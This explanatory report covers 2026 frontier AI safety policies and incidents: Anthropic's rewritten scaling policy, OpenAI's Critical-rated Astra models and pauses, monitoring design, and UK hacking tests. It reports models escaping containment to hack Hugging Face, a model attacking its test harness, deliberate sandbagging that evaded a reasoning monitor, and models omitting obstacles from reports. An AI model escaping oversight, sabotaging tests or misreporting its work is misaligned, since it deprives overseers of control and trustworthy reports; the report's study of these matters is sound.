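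Under version 3.4, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models were able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be crossed if AI progress reached double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, with automation a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, giving a baseline of nine-fold annual improvement. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

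If research by people alone would have slowed by half, and AI tools restored its earlier pace, Anthropic would not consider the second test met, even though the tools had doubled the rate of progress. It reasons that a steady overall pace may well continue. This is a fair way to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its research before it meets this test.

In May, Anthropic also redefined its threshold for new weapons. A model originally crossed it by giving significant help toward damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now a pandemic comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold requires less harm but a more specific ability, so it isn't clearly looser or stricter than the old one.

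### Goals that Anthropic grades but does not guarantee

The first of the new documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One is to be better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Another is to publish proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as risk rises.

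Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it. By April 2 it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to check, but starting a project doesn't make a model safer. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects.

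### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A system card describes one model at its release, while a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If the company starts using such a model internally between reports, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days of recognizing the added risk.

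In each report, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it. The old standard was whether the risk was acceptable. A company could now conclude that a risk is high and go ahead because it expects the benefits to be greater. It would have to say so publicly, which the old policy required only if the company used its competitor clause.

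The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. When Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk, and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
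- how that comparison affected its decision;
- what good it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is a real check, since people outside management can refuse. But Anthropic doesn't define "a major role", and the approval applies to the report, not to the release of a particular model, so a model can come out between two reports.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 29, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. They see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic can divide the report among several of them. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the full text within the company from all staff with regular clearance to at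 least 200 employees. It said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations involving competitors. Anthropic promises to delay in the first two.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
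| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, meaning those over the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would not trigger either promise.

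The second promise also no longer applies if a single competitor near that threshold is careless. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors have highly capable models, and two of those competitors have excellent safeguards but the third is careless. Anthropic could then continue without matching the two, unless their safeguards are cheap enough for the third situation to apply, and even then it would not have to delay.

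Missing evidence has the same effect. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't tell whether its competitors are far behind or well protected. It acknowledges that it will often not know enough about them to tell, and will have to use its judgment. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had to add protections when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold.

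In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. It called this a clarification. A company can always choose to stop its own work, so this addition expresses an intention but creates no obligation.

### Would one company's pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to what it calls a collective action problem, in which the danger to society comes from all developers together. If a careful company pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its place at the frontier, and with it much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

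The argument claims both that a pause achieves little if others continue and that it does harm. The second claim needs more support, because a careful company that stops at least removes the risk from its own models. To see how much more, suppose that over some period a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival's has an independent 3% chance.

| What happens | Risk from the careful company | Risk from the rival | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
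|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| The careful company pauses, and the rival carries on as before | 0% | 3% | 3.0% |
| The careful company pauses, and the rival speeds up or gets more careless | 0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| The careful company pauses, and the rival also takes more care | 0% | 1% | 1.0% |

The pause backfires only if it raises the rival's risk by about a third, from 3% to just under 4%. That could happen if customers, investors and researchers moved to the rival, or if the rival had been relying on the careful company's safety research. If the careful company's own risk were only 0.1%, an increase of about a thirtieth would be enough. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when its own models are much safer than everyone else's. But the old promise to pause applied when Anthropic could not show its models were safe enough, and the argument is weaker in that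 case.

Marginal risk is a weaker excuse for the irreversible danger in Anthropic's policy, sabotage by a misaligned model, than for most misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will help a terrorist, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, because the terrorist needs only one. But each company that uses a misaligned model to build its successors takes a separate risk of sabotage, and a competitor's recklessness doesn't reduce that risk.

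A company with a long lead can stop for a while without letting anyone else set the pace. Anthropic accepts this, which is why it made the first promise in the appendix. But a pause shortens the lead. Anthropic doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as significant, but if it were six months ahead and considered three months significant, the promise would cover about three months of delay.

How competitors would respond to a pause is the hardest part to predict. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act on the shared problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks that in today's politics a lone pause would instead look like a false alarm, and that some companies close behind would see an opportunity. Neither view has much evidence, since no leading developer had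 tried a long pause by then. The appendix has no promise for the case in the last row of the table, where competitors aren't yet careful but would become so if Anthropic stopped first.

Anthropic judges all of these facts itself, including whether a model is highly capable, how far behind its competitors are and how good their safeguards look, and it has a commercial interest in each answer. The board and the trust can restrain it when it openly relies on marginal risk, but most of their information about competitors comes from the company, which can't see those competitors clearly either. The argument may still be right, but a company could use it in good faith or bad, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

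### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky helped invent if-then commitments in 2023, though he was not at Anthropic when it made its own. His case for changing them is based less on competition than on how the old policy worked in practice. He argues that nobody knows enough about AI's future to choose binding commitments well, so a company will end up bound to some that it regrets.

He also thinks the old thresholds made honest assessment harder. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into very expensive security work or a pause, so its staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. Without that pressure, it should be easier to report a danger. This is a good argument for separating assessment from automatic consequences. But the separation also removes much of the reason outsiders cared about the assessment, since a finding of high risk no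 longer leads to any definite action.

Karnofsky thought the old policy required the impossible at its higher thresholds. Anthropic cites a RAND study which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but said this would have defeated the purpose of having them.

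Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and other companies. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A pause based on this evidence would have been hard to explain to anyone who was not already worried.

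Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he would favor one but has not published them. Publishing them would give outsiders a standard to judge the company by, even if the list were not binding.

### The assessment by Williams and Freund

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI but giving their own views, at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They set out three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would make things worse. It could have kept the promise and later used its competitor clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which Williams and Freund prefer, was to drop the promise openly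 and offer something in exchange.

The second option's drawback remains. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal contribution is small, and it has the same incentive to reach that conclusion. The improvement is that it must now set out the comparison with its competitors and get approval from the board and the trust if it relies heavily on that comparison.

They consider the Roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable, and welcome the reports' coverage of models that only Anthropic's staff use. They worry most that the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a report that admits to a high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less attention. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they consider the end of that promise a smaller loss than some other critics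 do.

They also think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. It could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have done either and stayed at the frontier, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why it did neither. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

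Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry in comments to TIME, which thezvi quotes. Without a fixed threshold, the danger might increase gradually, with no definite moment for people to react.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the trust. The policy had also contained a competitor clause since October 2024. On a strict reading, then, Anthropic followed its own procedure.

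Anthropic amended the document under a general power that had no conditions about competitors. It did not use the exception for competitors, which applied only when another developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The critics' case depends on what Anthropic and its staff had led people to believe. In 2023, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and emphasized the commitment to pause. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would stop. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it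 later wanted to back out.

After the change, Hubinger said he had only described where the lines were and had not claimed that they would never move. His words can be read that way, but a critic who asks when a company will stop presumably wants to know whether it really will. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn."

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new policy but conceded more. He said the company's tone, much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about AI. Thomas said staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before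 the public learned of it. People who joined or supported the company during that year because of the promise have a reasonable complaint.

thezvi's verdict is that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed it, and still broke its promises. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, and says that the company should be accountable for having made it. Neither thinks Anthropic should now pause merely because it once said it would. They object to the benefits it gained from a promise it didn't keep, and thezvi no longer wants it to describe its plans as commitments.

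He overstates the change when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly agreed to hold back. The appendix still promises a delay if Anthropic is first by a clear margin with a highly capable model. His description is accurate if Anthropic's lead is narrow, or if the model is dangerous but not highly capable in Anthropic's sense.

Anthropic seems to have kept to the letter of its policy but broken the promise that many people had reasonably taken from it. The same board can amend the new policy's appendix, so what happened to the earlier promises is relevant to how much readers can rely on the new promises to delay.

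### Google's version 3.1

Google DeepMind updated its policy on April 17, 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the company's critical capability levels, which mark the point where a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. It adds "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe harm.

There are two of these so far. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It reaches the second if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Hacking and manipulation have only critical levels.

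At either kind of level, Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, and an internal body must accept that risk before a general release. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case. It can skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the internal body accepts the risk. At the levels for AI research and loss of control, high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research or building security systems, need the same approval.

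Google still formally checks each model that has reached one of its levels before releasing it, while Anthropic has put more weight on periodic reports about all its models. In principle, Google's approach is better suited to harm that nobody can undo, because the decision has to come before the release. But Google gives no measurable definition of "acceptable". It also does not require the approval for further development, and it has dropped its 2024 wording about putting development on hold. If a model sets off an early warning but Google judges it to be still far from the critical level, Google may simply move the warning.

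Google still takes competitors' models into account when it assesses misuse, but it doesn't list them among the factors for deploying models that could automate AI research or escape oversight. The distinction is sensible because another company's misaligned model doesn't make Google's any safer.

Google's reasoning on security is close to Anthropic's. Google recommends strong protection against theft for a model that can automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

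Google's framework also gives outsiders less to examine than Anthropic's does. It contains no promise to publish the safety case. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not reduced, the company only "aims" to inform the government.

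## Models with dangerous hacking ability are restricted, then sold, April to November 2026

In April 2026, soon after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. According to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability and worried that hackers might misuse it. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software first.

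Mythos Preview was at least partly a real advance in hacking ability. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, designed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), on a network with a built-in weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This is a problem for Glasswing, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them.

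Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The February rewrite had dropped hacking from the policy's list of dangers, and the policy's promises to delay covered only models able to automate AI research. Anthropic's separate framework under California's SB 53 does cover cyberattacks, but the law sets no minimum for what a company must do about them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its scaling policy still had a relevant threshold.

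OpenAI took a different position that week when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity defenders. It said its existing safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of the models available then, and it wanted tighter controls only for models trained to be more permissive about security work.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model, so customers can still use the stronger one for most work. The Glasswing partners had about two months' head start. Anthropic had in effect followed an if-then commitment by holding a dangerous model back until protections were ready, but it had not written down the condition or the response in advance.

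The company kept a restricted tier afterwards. On September 1, it launched Fable 5.1 for the public and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organizations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a written threshold for hacking, but it had an accident before any of its models reached the Critical level. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* recounts that in July, during a test of hacking skill, two OpenAI models escaped containment, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Developers usually remove such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a model may be most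 dangerous during the tests meant to show whether it is safe to release.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI made this public on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

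The framework did not require that pause, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework already required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of High models, but the incident showed that OpenAI's closest monitoring was too narrow, because it had covered only the internal uses and training runs the company considered riskiest.

### "Cannot rule out", August 7

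Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release next, had no part in the incident. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organizations.

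Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking. The framework's duty to halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't be sure whether Astra had. Anthropic had a rule for doubtful cases, which it applied to Opus 4, but OpenAI's framework has none. OpenAI chose to be cautious, as it had with ChatGPT agent in 2025. It also told the White House about the planned delay, and an official there said the company had shared this voluntarily.

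OpenAI continued compliant work on Astra, while work that did not comply had to wait until the controls were in place. This was somewhat stricter than the framework, which calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Under the framework, work can resume as soon as the specification is written.

### The largest training run stays on hold, August 18

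Eleven days later, a significant amount of Astra work still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved well.

By then OpenAI had described how the new monitoring worked. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the work if they can't. Stopping by default suits harms that can't be undone, because staff can restart a training run but can't recall stolen data.

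Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. These costs and delays are better evidence of OpenAI accepting a commercial loss for safety than anything it did in 2025.

Critics could still call this a slowdown rather than a stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped and that the industry preferred the milder word "pacing". Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, though it had its own pause in November.

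On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that the new requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

### The Critical rating, September 1

OpenAI gave Astra its definite rating four days after restarting the run. By then the new safeguards were largely built, and OpenAI said in the post announcing the rating that they were sufficient for release.

Much of the evidence came from tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, without hints. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed 12 more hours to break into the official version. The operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's developers.

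The security company Irregular separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires success against many hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra didn't meet that definition, but it took the more cautious view of the mixed evidence. OpenAI also discounted Astra's most impressive result, a perfect score on a public benchmark, because Astra may have memorized old flaws from its training data.

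OpenAI was less prepared with its standard for safeguards. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the update. It therefore worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed while building them for Astra. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the "cannot rule out" statement. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision were both informed by an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI gave the public a summary that left out details that might help attackers.

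### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and against Astra attacking such a system without anyone asking it to.

Astra's own refusals are the first protection against criminals. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the test left out the classifiers and account monitoring that back up the refusals, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

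OpenAI also tested the safeguards together. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. The search found new ways of getting help with attacks, which OpenAI then addressed. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that were serious by OpenAI's criteria. They had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would have.

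For the second danger, OpenAI created a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at maximum effort without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test was narrow and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

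Transformer read the system card as a worrying description of a model that researchers can't understand or confidently control, partly because Astra often recognizes that it is being tested and so might only be pretending to behave. OpenAI's own results partly support this reading. OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

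Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the finding is not evidence that it would do so on its own. The finding matters little for the hacking threshold, which Astra had already crossed. It matters more for the thresholds that OpenAI says Astra did not reach (Critical in biology and High in AI self-improvement), because those ratings depend on the model performing as well as it can.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behavior when customers use it, a safeguard its framework does not list for High models. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model without approving each step first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot pause some requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface, because nothing links them into a single conversation.

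### Who could buy Astra, and what they got

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Some cybersecurity customers got it that day, and other paying customers were to follow, but OpenAI excluded its free and cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced security work to a small group of testers, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders. Organizations apply for their teams, while individuals have to verify their identity and add extra security to their accounts. On a test of whether the model would write a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version 92%. On authorized practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first,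 so the restriction hurts those who have only the ordinary version.

OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. It said this was more friction than it ultimately wanted and that it planned to reduce it.

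### Would the 2023 framework have barred the release?

In 2023 OpenAI promised not to release any model that scored above Medium. Astra scored Critical, so at first sight OpenAI has sold a model that it once promised not even to develop further.

But the 2023 rule applied to a model's score with its safeguards in place, which OpenAI planned to measure by repeating the capability tests. The ordinary version of Astra declines nearly all requests to demonstrate an attack, so it would have done very badly on some of those tests, and OpenAI could have scored it medium on that basis. OpenAI could also have defended the Daybreak Blue version, because limiting access to trusted parties counted as a safeguard.

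A stricter scorer could have reached the opposite conclusion, because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards would give the attacker a model with Critical ability, regardless of how the model scored when it refused requests. The 2023 rule did not settle how scoring should account for possible jailbreaks.

So the old framework would probably not have barred the release by itself. But OpenAI would have had to claim that Astra with safeguards posed no more than a "medium" risk, a level it had defined in advance. In 2026 it had to claim only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for outsiders to challenge.

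### GPT-6.1 stays in the laboratory, and GPT-6.2 goes on sale

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developers conference. It never released that version, though early reports called the decision a delay.

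This was the clearest case in these months of OpenAI withholding a finished product. But the decision is hard to connect to a particular rule, because the problem was the model's conduct, for which the framework sets no capability threshold, and Saachi Jain described the standard only as "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on sale in the meantime, so it gave up less than it would have by withholding its only leading model. It could also correct this kind of fault by training the model further, which makes a short delay for that purpose easy to justify.

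OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and admitted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

The system card also records some regressions. In early tests, the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted their refusals. The models also failed more often to mention obstacles when reporting on their work, a problem OpenAI was still investigating. This resembles one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but OpenAI had not published a passing score, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed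 since GPT-6.1 failed that allowed GPT-6.2 to pass.

Dangerous hacking ability quickly became cheaper. The lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs a fifth of the launch price of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. On a test that used recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of its attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In September, OpenAI had rated an earlier lighter model, GPT-6 Sol, only High.

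### The British test with the safeguards off

On December 1, AISI published a test of what the Astra models can do without restrictions. The test uses a simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a way in. Experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026.

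| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about this result. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or security team. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September onward. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organization.

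Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. AISI did not give the models a human partner. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and expects bigger budgets or better tools to improve the results.

The test shows how much depends on the model's safeguards, and what a thief could do with stolen weights. It doesn't measure the risk from the product that OpenAI sells, because customers get the model with those safeguards on. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, so an alert within 30 minutes could stop such an attack partway, provided that the monitor detected it.

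### What patching can repair

Developers can send out a software update, called a patch, to remove a flaw within hours. Nobody can protect the public from a new biological virus that quickly, so harm from hacking is easier to limit. But a patch removes only the flaw and leaves much of the damage from an attack unrepaired.

| Situation | What a patch achieves | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
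| Nobody has exploited the flaw yet | Removes the danger wherever people install it | Old equipment that cannot take updates |
| An intruder is already inside | Closes the original way in | Any other access the intruder has since gained |
| An intruder has copied private data or model weights | Prevents another theft by the same route | The copies |
| An attack has shut down a hospital or power grid | Helps engineers restore service safely | Injuries and deaths during the outage |
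| An attack is spreading by itself between computers | Protects machines that get the patch in time | Damage to the machines already hit |

OpenAI plans its safeguards around three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The financial losses might be partly recoverable, since banks keep records and can reverse some transactions, but deaths from a failed water or power supply are permanent. How much of the damage from a self-spreading attack becomes permanent depends largely on how quickly people patch the software.

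Speed is therefore the NCSC's main concern. It advises organizations to take hours instead of days to patch systems that must stay on the internet, and to replace or disconnect exposed old equipment they can neither patch nor monitor. It thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organizations on their own. Defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

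### What a head start buys

Giving a model with dangerous hacking ability to defenders first makes sense because they can use the delay to fix flaws that an attacker would need, which can reduce the harm. The usual reason to delay a release is to learn whether a model is dangerous, but here the company already knows that it is.

The results of Project Glasswing suggest that finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may be minor, and some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but a long backlog would be unsurprising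 because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software.

Suppose a model finds 5,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 300 a month. In a six-month head start, they would fix 1,800 and leave 3,200. Doubling the rate of repair would achieve as much as doubling the head start, without restricting the model for longer. OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it had Astra write patches as well as reports for the flaws the model found in testing.

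A fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Defenders' head start protects people only once they have installed the update, which large technology companies can do quickly. A small hospital with old machines benefits from fixes to widely used software, but the organizations selected for a restricted program are probably not looking for flaws in the hospital's own systems.

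Open models, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls, also limit the head start. On most 2026 estimates, they trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the abilities seen in Zero Energy, and attackers will then be able to run them without any of the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra.

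## Reviewers with inside access, August to November 2026

Most of what the public knew about these models in the summer of 2026 came from the companies that sold them. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. Over the next three months, METR reviewed parts of it, at first from the unredacted text alone and later from Anthropic's internal data.

### The August Risk Report

The 186-page report covers February to July 15, 2026, and includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release and considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic assesses the risks from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low. It kept its rating for automated research at low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*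 (2026) found the company noticeably less sure of that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious admission is in the weapons chapter. Anthropic introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026. The gap may have done no harm, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and better known to Anthropic. But nobody outside the company could have found the gap by reading its 2025 account of those safeguards.

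Anthropic also listed mistakes in how it trains and runs its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses several, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading during training. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, making that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

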